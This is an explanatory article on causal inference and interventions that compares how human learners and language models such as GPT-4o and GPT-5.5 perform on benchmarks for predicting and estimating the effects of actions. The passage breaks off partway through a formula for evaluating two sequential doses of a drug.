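# How well language models estimate the effects of acting on a system, and how they compare with human causal learners

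## Observing, intervening and deciding in sequence

Causal inference is the study of what happens when somebody changes one part of a system. A doctor prescribing a drug or an engineer restarting a server wants to know what will change and by how much. Ordinary statistics describes how often things occur together, and inferring the effects of an action from that takes extra assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) include this requirement in their definition of the field in *Causal Inference*.

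Predicting the effects of actions has become a practical problem for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text. Companies and researchers now run these models as agents, where the model takes an action in some environment, receives the result and acts again. At every step it has to predict roughly what its next action will change. People face the same problem, and psychologists have studied how they handle it, so the models can be compared with humans.

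### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows connect variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a patient's age, a dose, or whether the patient recovered. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, and following the arrows can never lead from a variable back to itself. The parents of B are the variables with an arrow into B, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from B by following the arrows.

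A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its parents and from chance. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives a small example: salary = 2 × years of schooling + 3 × years in the profession. Its graph has two arrows, both pointing at salary. The equation works in only one direction, since raising someone's salary does not increase their years of schooling. Most everyday causal knowledge covers only the graph. For example, people know that height affects performance in basketball, but few would try to quantify the effect.

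Three positions in a graph matter especially:

- A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together.
- A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. If a drug lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure helps patients recover, then blood pressure is a mediator.
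- A collider is an effect of two or more other variables. Gender and family income may both affect the qualifications a person ends up with, which makes qualifications a collider.

Colliders are the least intuitive of these, because they cause trouble only when people are sorted by them, which creates an association that was not there before. Gender and family income are unrelated across the whole population, but they may well be related among people with the same degree. If the degree is harder for women to get, the women who hold it will tend to come from richer families than the men who do.

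An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines it as replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X and keeps every arrow from X to other variables. Suppose a city shuts all its ice cream shops. Sales no longer depend on the weather, but the weather still affects crime, and the crime rate does not change. The definition assumes that the act of setting X has no side effects. A drug forced on a patient against religious objections might work differently from the same drug taken willingly, and the model would then need an extra variable for the coercion.

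The total effect of an action is the change it produces in an outcome along all paths. The direct effect is the change it produces when every other variable is held fixed. In the salary equation, suppose each extra year at school means one less year in the profession. The extra year then adds 2 to salary directly and subtracts 3 through lost experience, so the direct effect is +2 and the total effect is −1. A student deciding whether to stay on needs the total effect, while someone checking whether an employer rewards schooling itself needs the direct effect.

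"Holding fixed" here means intervening on the mediator as well as on the cause. It is not enough to compare people who happen to have the same value of it. In *The Effects of Interventions*, a later chapter of the textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, the example is discrimination in hiring. Comparing equally qualified men and women looks like a fair test, but if family income also helps people get hired, the comparison mixes gender with income, for the reason just given about colliders. The direct effect can also differ with the level of the mediator: an employer might disfavour women for highly qualified jobs and men for the others. (Medical statisticians also use a "natural" direct effect, which, as *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* sets out, leaves the mediator at whatever level it would have had without the treatment.)

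### One hospital, two questions

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half with mild cases and half with severe ones. Doctors give a treatment to 20% of the mild patients and 80% of the severe ones. The treatment raises the recovery rate from 0.8 to 0.9 among mild patients and from 0.4 to 0.5 among severe patients.

| | Treated | of whom recover | Untreated | of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
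| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.90) | 400 | 320 (0.80) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (0.50) | 100 | 40 (0.40) |
| All | 500 | 290 (0.58) | 500 | 360 (0.72) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones (0.58 against 0.72), although the treatment helps everyone who gets it. Severity is a confounder because patients with more severe illness are more likely to be treated and less likely to recover. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

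The figure of 0.58 is the right forecast for somebody who learns only that a certain patient got the treatment, because the treatment is a sign that the patient was probably a severe case. Statisticians call this conditioning. It means picking out the records of treated patients and looking at how they fared, without changing anything in the hospital. But a manager who reads the bottom row as advice and abolishes the treatment is making a mistake.

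What the manager needs is P(Y | do(X=x)), the recovery rate if every patient got the same treatment decision. Write X for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for severity, and imagine a second hospital that treats everybody. Let Pm stand for probabilities there. Two things are the same in both hospitals. The share of severe cases is the same, Pm(z) = P(z), because treatment does not alter how ill people are when they arrive. So is the recovery rate at a given severity and treatment, Pm(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z), because the body responds to the drug in the same way whatever the doctor's reason for giving it. One thing differs. In the second hospital severity has no bearing on who gets treatment, so Pm(z | x) = Pm(z). Putting these together gives:

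P(y | do(x)) = Pm(y | x)
 = Σz Pm(y | x, z) Pm(z | x)
 = Σz Pm(y | x, z) Pm(z)
 = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The last line is the adjustment formula. It contains only quantities that the first hospital's records supply. For this case:

- treat everyone: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- treat no one: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60

The average effect of the treatment is therefore +0.10, whereas the plain comparison gave −0.14. Both calculations use the same recovery rates and differ only in the weights. The plain comparison weights mild and severe cases by their shares within each group (0.2 and 0.8 among the treated, 0.8 and 0.2 among the untreated), while the formula uses their shares among all patients (0.5 and 0.5). Under current practice 650 of the 1,000 patients recover, so treating everyone would lead to 50 more recoveries and treating no one to 50 fewer.

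### When the formula is valid

The formula gives a number for any choice of Z, but that number is the causal effect only if Z suits the graph. The usual test is the back-door criterion, which requires that Z contain no descendant of X and that it block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Such paths carry association but no effect of X. Holding a variable constant blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A collider already blocks the path, and holding it constant opens the path.

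Researchers can sometimes adjust for confounding without measuring the confounder. In one example from *The Effects of Interventions*, social status, which was not recorded, affects both who takes a drug and how much patients weigh, and weight affects recovery. Adjusting for weight is enough because the only confounding path between the drug and recovery runs through weight.

If the hospital's doctors had also considered how frail a patient looked, and nobody had recorded it, adjusting for severity alone would give a wrong answer, and nothing in the records would reveal the error. The formula also needs treated and untreated patients at every level of Z. If the doctors had treated all the severe cases, the records would contain no recovery rate for untreated severe patients, and the second sum would be missing a term. A randomised trial avoids confounding. When a coin flip determines who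 gets treatment, no arrow points into X, so a simple comparison of the two groups estimates the effect.

The first condition, about descendants, is easy to overlook. The same counts as in the table above could come from a trial in which a coin decides who gets the treatment and the rows record a complication that appears a week later. The treatment makes the complication more common (80% of treated patients against 20% of the rest), and the complication is a mediator. The total effect of the treatment is then the plain difference, −0.14, and the hospital should stop giving it. The +0.10 within each row is the direct effect, provided that nothing unrecorded affects both the complication and recovery. Pearl and colleagues make the same point with a table of 700 patients, in which the correct reading reverses when the rows record blood pressure after treatment instead of gender.

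So identical numbers can support opposite decisions, and no statistical test of the data in the table can show which story is true. The graph has to come from knowing how hospitals work, from the order of events, or from trying something and watching what happens.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

Most decisions are part of a sequence. A patient's condition on Thursday, for example, is partly the result of the treatment a doctor gave on Monday. The notation for interventions extends easily to sequences. In *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on causal analysis of data over time, do(X_t = x_t) fixes a variable at one moment and deletes the arrows into it at that moment only. Estimating the effects of a sequence of actions is harder. Pearl and Robins (2013), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, discuss AIDS patients who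 receive a drug against a form of pneumonia at two times. The first prescription affects whether patients have episodes of pneumonia, and those episodes are a reason for the second prescription. An analyst therefore can neither ignore the episodes nor adjust for them in the ordinary way, and has to work through the actions in order.

Later decisions can also depend on what earlier ones revealed. We then need to evaluate a rule, such as "treat if severe". For a single decision, we change the adjustment formula slightly by using the action that the rule prescribes at each level of Z. Treating only the severe cases in the hospital gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Treating only the mild ones also gives 0.65, since the benefit is the same in both groups.

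Intervening also adds evidence about the direction of causation, which passive observation often leaves open, as Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) explain in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*. If two variables move together, "A affects B" and "B affects A" may fit the records equally well, and setting A from outside to see whether B moves can settle which is right. Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, describe an imaginary science assistant that knows A causes both B and C but doesn't know whether B affects C. It learns nothing new from seeing B and C move together, because A would produce that anyway. If it hears that somebody set B from outside and C still moved with B, it can conclude that B affects C.

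An agent gets evidence about the effects of acting from its own actions, as long as it learns from the results and does not treat its own choice as a clue to facts it has not observed. The action with the most immediate benefit may also provide the least information. For example, a hospital that treats every patient from the first day will never learn from its own records how patients do without the treatment.

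### What a language model can draw on

A language model can use up to three sources of information to answer a question about an action: causal links stated in the prompt (the text that the user supplies), data, and what it learned in training. Each source leads to different tasks.

When a prompt includes the causal links between variables, the model's task is to deduce the effect of an intervention from them. For example, if a model is told that severity affects treatment and recovery, and that treatment affects recovery, it should conclude that treating everyone will change recovery but not severity on arrival. If the prompt uses invented names or single letters for the variables, the model has no facts about them to recall and must rely on the stated links.

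When there is data, the task is estimation, as in the step from the table to 0.70 and 0.60. With simpler records, the questions are simpler too, such as whether an action works at all or which of several possible causes produced an effect, but people still often get them wrong.

Sometimes the prompt gives only a description, with no causal links or numbers, and the model has to predict from general knowledge. For example, it may be asked whether a text message the day before will bring more people to their vaccination appointments, and how many more. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, call this effect prediction and sum it up as "What if I do...?" They distinguish it from asking what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. They also separate general causal facts, such as that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, from claims about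 a particular situation, such as whether smoking caused this patient's cancer. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two levels of causal reasoning: retrieving causal knowledge from memory or from the prompt, and deducing causal knowledge that may be new.

An agent that can act can also produce data. It can find out by trial which causes are necessary for an effect and how they combine, plan experiments when it can run only a few, and revise its plans based on what its earlier actions did.

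When these sources disagree, the correct answer depends on the question. If a prompt describes an imaginary world in which smoking protects the lungs, a deduction about that world should follow the prompt. If the prompt reports ten real patients whose outcomes contradict decades of medical evidence, a sensible estimate gives those outcomes some weight, but less than the earlier evidence.

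## Working out what an action changes when the causal links are known

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down by hand does not cause rain, because air pressure drives both the needle and the weather. Anyone who knows the causal links can work this out, since an intervention can change only the variable it sets and the variables that one affects, directly or indirectly.

### What people do

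Psychologists call the two situations seeing and doing. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested whether people tell them apart. In one experiment, 48 students in Göttingen read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half learned that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan (a common cause). The other half learned that sonin causes pixin, which in turn causes xanthan (a chain). Both groups then studied the same records of 20 animals. Levels of the three substances were all high in eight animals, all normal in eight, and mixed in four.

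The students then imagined 20 new animals and estimated how many would have high xanthan. In one question the animals happened to have high sonin, and in another somebody had raised their sonin.

The correct answers can be calculated from the records. Half of all animals have high pixin. Among them, 9 in 10 have high sonin and 9 in 10 have high xanthan. Among the other animals, each proportion is 1 in 10. An animal found to have high sonin has a 90% chance of high pixin, so its chance of high xanthan is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or about 16 animals in 20. If pixin is the common cause, raising sonin leaves the chance of high pixin at 50%, and the chance of high xanthan is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or 10 animals in 20. In the chain, raising sonin also raises pixin, so the answer is again about 16.

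The table gives the students' average answers, with the correct ones in brackets.

| | Sonin found high | Sonin raised | Sonin found normal | Sonin lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 14.8 (16) | 9.0 (10) | 3.3 (4) | 6.3 (10) |
| Chain | 13.7 (16) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 3.1 (4) |

The students correctly gave different answers for seeing and doing under the common cause, and nearly the same answers under the chain. Both groups had identical records with no interventions, so the students must have used the arrows.

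Participants did worse when the action lowered a variable. In the common-cause model, lowering sonin should have no effect on xanthan, yet the average answer dropped to 6.3. An experiment with 50 other students and five substances produced the same error. The correct answer was 10 in both conditions, but the average was 8.5 when the action raised the substance and 4.8 when it lowered it. Some participants explained that pushing one substance below its normal level might lower another too. Waldmann and Hagmayer also suspected that some people had answered a question about changing a substance's level as if it were about observing that level.

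In a version about sick dogs, people reasoned partly as if removing a symptom also removed its cause. A bacterium causes both stomach trouble and antibodies, and 80% of the dogs carry it. If a vet gives all the dogs a substance that cures the stomach trouble, about 15 in 20 should still have antibodies, because the cure does not affect the infection. People's average answer was 9.0. When the substance caused stomach trouble instead, the correct answer was still 15, and the average answer was 13.3.

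The students used the numbers they had seen. When only 20% of the dogs were infected, their average estimates for the same two questions fell to 5.9 and 8.3, against a correct answer of 5. But individual answers varied widely. For several of the questions about doing, the standard deviation was around 6 on a scale from 0 to 20, so an average close to the correct answer does not mean that most students answered correctly.

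### GPT-3 on the same task

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on a version of this task. The prompt listed 20 wine casks and whether each contained substances A, B and C. It then gave the causal links, either that A causes both B and C, or that B causes A and A causes C. GPT-3 had to estimate how many of 20 new casks would contain C if somebody had added B to them by hand, or if a test had found B in them.

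Under the common cause, GPT-3 correctly predicted how many casks with added B would contain C, and it rightly expected more casks with C when a test had found B. Its one error was that it did not lower its estimate when a test found no B. Under the chain, adding B should be as good a sign of C as finding it, but GPT-3 gave exactly the same predictions as under the common cause. It had apparently not used the sentences about causal links, and Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers under the common cause were probably accidental.

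GPT-3 had done better on a short story about an allergic reaction, correctly picking the object to remove. But such stories come from well-known experiments and may have been in its training text. Small wording changes in other stories of this kind made it answer incorrectly.

A test on a single graph would have made GPT-3 appear to have an ability it lacked. *CausalFlip* (2026) guards against this by pairing similarly worded yes-or-no causal questions whose correct answers are opposite because their underlying graphs differ. The graphs include confounders, chains and colliders. The test divides the pairs between training and test questions, which lowers the score of a model that has learned to answer from the wording.

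### Which links survive an intervention

Kasetty and colleagues test only whether a model can identify which causal relations an intervention breaks. Their benchmark has no numbers, so a model cannot fail because of poor arithmetic, as it can on CLadder, an earlier benchmark that requires probability calculations.

They define the "intervention effect" on a pair of variables as C(G) − C(G′), where G is the original causal graph and G′ is the graph after the intervention, without the arrows into the variable that was set. C is 1 if a path of arrows leads from the first variable in the pair to the second, and 0 otherwise. Deleting arrows can break a path but never create one, so the effect is 1 if the intervention broke the relation between the two variables and 0 if it left the relation unchanged.

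Take the chain A→B→C:

| Variable set | Does A affect B? | Does A affect C? | Does B affect C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |

In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, setting B ends A's influence on C, because B no longer responds to A. B still affects C. Setting A breaks no links, since no arrow points to A. If A instead has separate arrows to B and C, setting B breaks only the link from A to B, so A still affects C.

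A program turns each problem into a prompt. It names the variables, writes out each arrow in the form "z causes b", and adds that these are all the known relationships. It then states, using the do( ) notation, that someone has performed a perfect intervention on one of the variables. The prompt ends with a yes-or-no question about whether one variable causes a change in another.

Kasetty and colleagues use a second prompt to ask the same question about the original graph, without the intervention. They need both answers because two errors can cancel out. Suppose somebody sets A in the chain, and the question is whether B affects C. The correct answer is yes both before and after the intervention. If a model answers no both times, it has misread the graph, but its answers correctly imply that nothing changed. A model therefore gets credit only if it gets both the original relation and the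 effect of the intervention right. Flipping a coin for each question would score 0.25 on average.

The table below gives accuracies when the variables were named with random letters. Each range runs from the model's lowest accuracy on any variable to its highest.

| Model | A→B | B←A→C | A→B→C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.36–0.80 | 0.36–0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.78–0.96 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.97–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 | 0.98–1.0 |
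| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.91–1.0 | 0.87–1.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.40–0.50 | 0.16–0.56 | 0.56–0.69 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.47–0.96 | 0.38–0.53 |

The two LLaMA models, from Meta, were small (7 and 8 billion parameters) and failed in different ways. LLaMA-2 often misread the graph itself, answering 59% to 84% of the questions without an intervention correctly. LLaMA-3 rarely misread the graph, with 94% to 100% correct on the same questions, but made errors when it had to apply the intervention.

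A model could also answer some questions correctly by repeating the links in the prompt and ignoring the intervention. This strategy works when the intervention breaks no links, but fails when it breaks the relation in question. GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did about equally well in both cases, so they were not relying on it. GPT-3.5 had one significant drop, from 0.47 to 0.20, when the intervention set C in the common-cause graph.

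### Familiar names

A model trained on many statements that altitude affects temperature might still answer as if it does after an intervention has cut the link. To test for this, Kasetty and colleagues compared variables named with random letters to variables named in two other ways. One set of names came from real cause-and-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature, in a public collection, the Tübingen pairs. The other set shuffled the same words to produce statements such as "altitude causes horsepower".

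On questions where an arrow runs from A to B and somebody sets B, GPT-4o scored 1.0 with letters, 0.93 with real pairs and 0.73 with shuffled pairs. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.93, 0.80 and 0.73, and GPT-4 was right every time. The odd statements in the shuffled pairs seem to have caused more trouble than remembered facts, since the real pairs should have been the hardest if memory were overriding the prompt.

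The results across all questions, not just those about remembered pairs, are less reassuring. When A was set in the common-cause graph, GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 0.96 with letters to 0.62 with real names, even though setting A removes no causal links and so gave the model no remembered link to discard. Familiar words made the task harder in some way that the memory test was not designed to detect.

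These results cover models from 2023 and 2024 on three graphs with at most three variables. The program drew names only fifteen times per task, so one wrong answer about a relation lowers the score for that relation by about 0.07. Yes-or-no answers also don't show how large an effect is or whether the available data could establish it.

### When a story contradicts what the model remembers

In the benchmark with shuffled names, the links still came as a short, explicit list. Users usually describe a situation in ordinary prose, which is considerably harder for models to work from. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, wrote stories around known causal chains and asked models whether one event in the story caused another. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, and her happiness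 improves her thinking. The stressful job therefore leads to happiness in the story, although general knowledge suggests the opposite.

The study's main model was GPT-4o. The study also used chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from web pages, and compared cases where the story agreed with the model's general knowledge to cases where it conflicted with that knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

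| | Direct question | Reasoning step by step first | Extracted graph only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written story, no conflict | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model-written story, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Sentences from web pages, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Sentences from web pages, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

In the last column, the model wrote out the whole causal graph of the story, and the researchers read the answer off that graph. This nearly eliminated the effect of the conflict. The model could evidently extract the stated links from the text, but it often did not use them when asked directly about two events.

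Sentence order had a similar influence. When a story mentioned effects before their causes, GPT-4o often took the event mentioned first for the cause, and its accuracy fell further as the chains grew longer. Extracting the graph solved this problem too, but the improvement disappeared when Yamin and colleagues gave the model its own graph together with the original story. It is therefore better to have the model write down the links and then answer from those alone. This helped much less with stories that contained common causes and colliders, although accuracy on those was only a little lower to begin with.

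Some errors on the web sentences are debatable. One chain led from stream bank erosion to higher prices, with each link backed by a sentence from a web page. The researchers count the first event as a cause of the last, but a careful human reader might accept every link and still doubt that erosion raises prices. The stories the model wrote are better evidence, because colleagues who had not seen the graphs correctly identified the order of events in 98 of 100 stories.

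In two 2025 studies, language models did better when the prompt agreed with what they knew than when it contradicted it. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested logical deduction more generally and reports an average accuracy of 72% when the premises matched the models' knowledge and 58% when they contradicted it, even though the models were instructed to use only the premises. The gap was 20 percentage points for Qwen-2-72B, one of the most capable models in that test. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 with its reasoning mode scored between 90% and 100% on causal questions when the prompt agreed with their knowledge, but scenarios that contradicted it were harder.

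Remembered facts do not override stated ones in every model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a case in which a user gave DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, information that contradicted what it knew. The model's reasoning included both the contradiction and an explicit decision to follow the user. DeepSeek-V3 also tended to follow the user, but without this explicit step.

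### Larger systems

Real systems have more than three variables, and a useful prediction gives the value of each one. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a language model a complete structural causal model as computer code, with one to ten variables and a rule for each. Under one medical rule, a patient becomes "colonized" after low exposure to an infection and "infected" after high exposure. Other systems use meaningless four-letter names. The question fixes one or more variables from outside, and the language model has to give the resulting value of every variable.

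GPT-5.5 answered 45% of the intervention questions correctly with meaningless names and 61% with medical names. The two sets of questions used different systems, so the medical names may not explain the whole difference. The researchers did not standardise how much reasoning each model could do, and GPT-5.5 might score higher under other settings.

Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was right 90% of the time with one variable, 44% with three, 23% with five and 5% with ten. The last three scores are close to the 42%, 24% and 6% expected from a model that gets each variable right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The decline is therefore consistent with errors simply accumulating, and there is no sign of a particular size at which the model stops understanding the problem. If GPT-5.5's errors accumulate in the same way, its average of 45% corresponds to getting each variable right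 about 85% of the time, and it would solve a system of ten variables completely about one time in five.

Scoring the whole system is strict, since an agent may care about only one outcome, but in a chain, an error about an early variable can lead to errors about all the later ones. An agent that can run programs could avoid most of these errors by replacing the rule for the variable it sets with a constant and running the code, which is how Astorga and colleagues obtained the correct answers. It would first have to write the code, which is not trivial when the causal links are described in prose. Given the written rules of a clinical scale for stroke severity, Qwen2.5-7B produced a program with the right causal structure in 20 of 100 attempts when it wrote the whole program at once, and in 52 of 100 when it added one variable at a time.

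## Calculating the size of an effect from data

A causal graph shows which variables an action can change, but not by how much. Estimating the size of the effect requires data, and most of the difficult decisions come before the calculation.

The analyst first has to specify which effect to calculate, because "the effect of the treatment" can mean more than one number. In the hypothetical hospital, the treatment added 0.10 to every patient's chance of recovery, so it did not matter which patients we averaged over. Suppose it had added 0.20 for mild cases and 0.05 for severe ones. The average effect would then be 0.125 over all patients, but 0.08 over the patients whom doctors currently treat, because four fifths of them are severe cases. A manager choosing between treating everyone and treating no one needs the 0.125, while one considering whether to withdraw the treatment from the patients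 who now get it needs the 0.08.

The next step is identification, which means working out whether the data can reveal that effect at all, and which variables to adjust for. If the records include the confounders, the adjustment formula is enough. If they don't, the analyst can look for a situation that gets around the problem:

- An instrument is a variable that changes who gets the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way.
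- A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that determines who gets the treatment.
- Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group, and assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel.

The analyst can then estimate the effect and its uncertainty. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, the adjusted effect is +0.10 with a standard error of 0.033, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. The plain comparison gives the wrong answer, −0.14, with a slightly narrower interval, from −0.20 to −0.08. A confidence interval reflects chance variation in the sample and doesn't show whether the analyst has left out a confounder.

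### CLadder

In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a program that generates causal questions for language models. Each question contains a short story, a causal graph described in words and some probabilities, and has a yes-or-no answer. Four of the ten question types concern the size of an effect: the average effect, the effect on those who got the treatment, and the natural direct and indirect effects. The others cover simple probabilities, correlation, the choice of variables to adjust for, collider bias, explaining away, and what would have happened if one fact had been different.

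Early models did little better than guessing, and Jin and colleagues concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used the same program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested old and new models on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, overall and for four of the question types.

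| | All types | Average effect | Effect on the treated | Collider bias | "What if" with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5 | 74.9 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 | 71.0 | 98.5 | 74.3 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81.4 | 96.2 | 81.6 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 88.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 48.6 |

The last row shows a random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees. After training on other CLadder questions, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 did without reasoning, even though it received only surface features of each question, such as its length, whether certain words occur in it, and which of the first two probabilities is larger.

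It could do so because the generator leaves patterns in its questions. Many questions about average effects give the outcome's probability with and without the action, and a model can answer by checking which is larger. That rule fails when there is a reversal like the hospital's, but it is nearly always right in CLadder. For collider bias, the program doesn't use the graph or the numbers. The answer is "no" whenever the question asks whether one variable affects the other, and "yes" whenever the question asks whether one doesn't affect the other.

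Clarke and colleagues think that recent models most likely score high because of patterns they learned from the many public copies of CLadder. When they deleted the background and the description of the graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong.

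This is good evidence that a high CLadder score does not prove causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that the models are not reasoning. Somebody who knew all the formulas could often guess the missing graph from the probabilities in the question, and the direction of an effect from the story. Shortcuts alone also don't explain two of the results well. The random forest was at chance on the "what if" questions, where GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94%. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, which is a lot if the model was mainly recognising familiar patterns.

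The same models scored between 49% and 52% on CounterBench, a similar test with abstract names, while the random forest reached 79% without further training. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the skill does not transfer. But it is odd that models as different as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning both scored at chance, and the prompt's demand for a one-word answer may be part of the reason. A model can also answer yes or no correctly with a badly wrong estimate of the effect's size.

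### Wrong choices and wrong calculations

In newer benchmarks, the model has to calculate the effect from a data file. One question in *CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, comes from a 1993 paper by the economist David Card. The model has to estimate the effect of education on earnings from a 1976 survey of young men. A simple comparison of men with more and less schooling would also include the effects of other differences between them, so Card used the presence of a four-year college in a man's county as an instrument. The reference answer is 0.132 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.049. This means that each extra year of education raises wages by about 14%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 26%.

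On questions from real studies, four OpenAI models from GPT-4o-mini to o3 identified the right outcome 93% to 95% of the time, the right treatment 78% to 84% of the time, and the right control variables only 49% to 55% of the time. Their scores for choosing the method ranged from 18 to 65 out of 100, and they often defaulted to ordinary regression. Choosing a method was easier with tidier data. GPT-5-mini averaged 82 on both textbook examples and synthetic data, but 54 on real studies. Under two of the four prompting styles, o3's code ran to completion less than half the time.

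Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) score the choice of analysis and the calculation separately in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*. They gave GPT-5.3, with reasoning and a Python environment, 174 questions about 139 real datasets. It chose the right general method in 81% of cases and included the necessary controls in 76%, but got every part of the specification right in only 38%. Even so, its median error was 13.5%, and 83% of its estimates fell inside the reference analysis's 95% interval. Only two of the 174 estimates were statistically significant in the wrong direction.

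Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 gave the effect at the cutoff the wrong technical name, which doesn't necessarily change the estimate. Accepting those names would raise the share of fully correct specifications to 54% at most. Another 24 failures come from variations on a single dataset about home visits to infants, in which GPT-5.3 mistook an observational study for a randomised trial, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment".

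Leaving out necessary controls is a more serious fault, and GPT-5.3 did this in 42 cases, which partly overlap with those 24. For example, when asked how gender quotas in parliament affect health spending, it adjusted for nothing, although the reference analysis adjusts for five characteristics of each country. Accuracy also depended on the study design, with a median error of 4% where adjusting for recorded variables was enough and 50% where the question called for an instrumental variable.

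A 2016 competition for statisticians can be used to test how well a language model estimates effects when identification is already settled, because the organisers made sure that the 7,700 datasets recorded every confounder. Contestants had to write one script to analyse all the datasets without seeing them. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave the same instructions to OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and collected 20 scripts. Three crashed. Eight did about as well as the middling human entries, and none of the 20 matched the best. Two had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The code behind these extreme errors ran without error messages but contained conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the sample incorrectly. An agent that first tried its script on simulated data would probably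 have noticed errors of that size.

Code crashes matter less with the models of late 2026. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave twelve agents synthetic datasets with accompanying stories and let them write and run code. Tool and code failures were the smallest class of error, and every model could identify the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The models differed in whether they recognised that some questions have no answer.

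In one of the stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and the soil's permeability, which nobody has recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. Even if the subsidy is a valid instrument, on its own it reveals at most the effect for the farmers whose decision it changes, and Leban and colleagues ask for the average over all farmers. The correct response to such a question is to decline to give a number. The most common reasoning error in the study was to claim that the data could identify an effect when they could not, usually by relying on an instrument. Even models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra did best on the yes-or-no and abstention tasks, with 96% right on an exam modelled on real studies and 90% on a harder one.

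Astra, like every other model in the study, was weakest at estimating uncertainty. The 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was centred correctly but too narrow. An agent with this fault will act on a small difference between two options when the data don't show which is better. Most human entries in the 2016 competition also had intervals that were too narrow, though generally less so than Codex's. Early errors also dominate when agents have to collect the data themselves. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), 94.4% of errors came before the final inference step.

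### Two actions in order

Ordinary adjustment fails when the first action affects the reasons for the second, as with the AIDS patients' two prescriptions. Take a hypothetical drug that doctors give in up to two doses. Between the doses they measure a marker in the blood. Without the first dose, the marker is bad in 60% of patients, and with it in 30%. Recovery then depends on the marker and the second dose:

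| | Second dose | No second dose |
|---|---|---|
| Marker good | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Marker bad | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Write a1 and a2 for the two decisions, l for the marker and Y for recovery. The expected outcome of a plan is

E[Y | do(a1, a2)] = Σl P(l | a1) E[Y | a1, l, a2]

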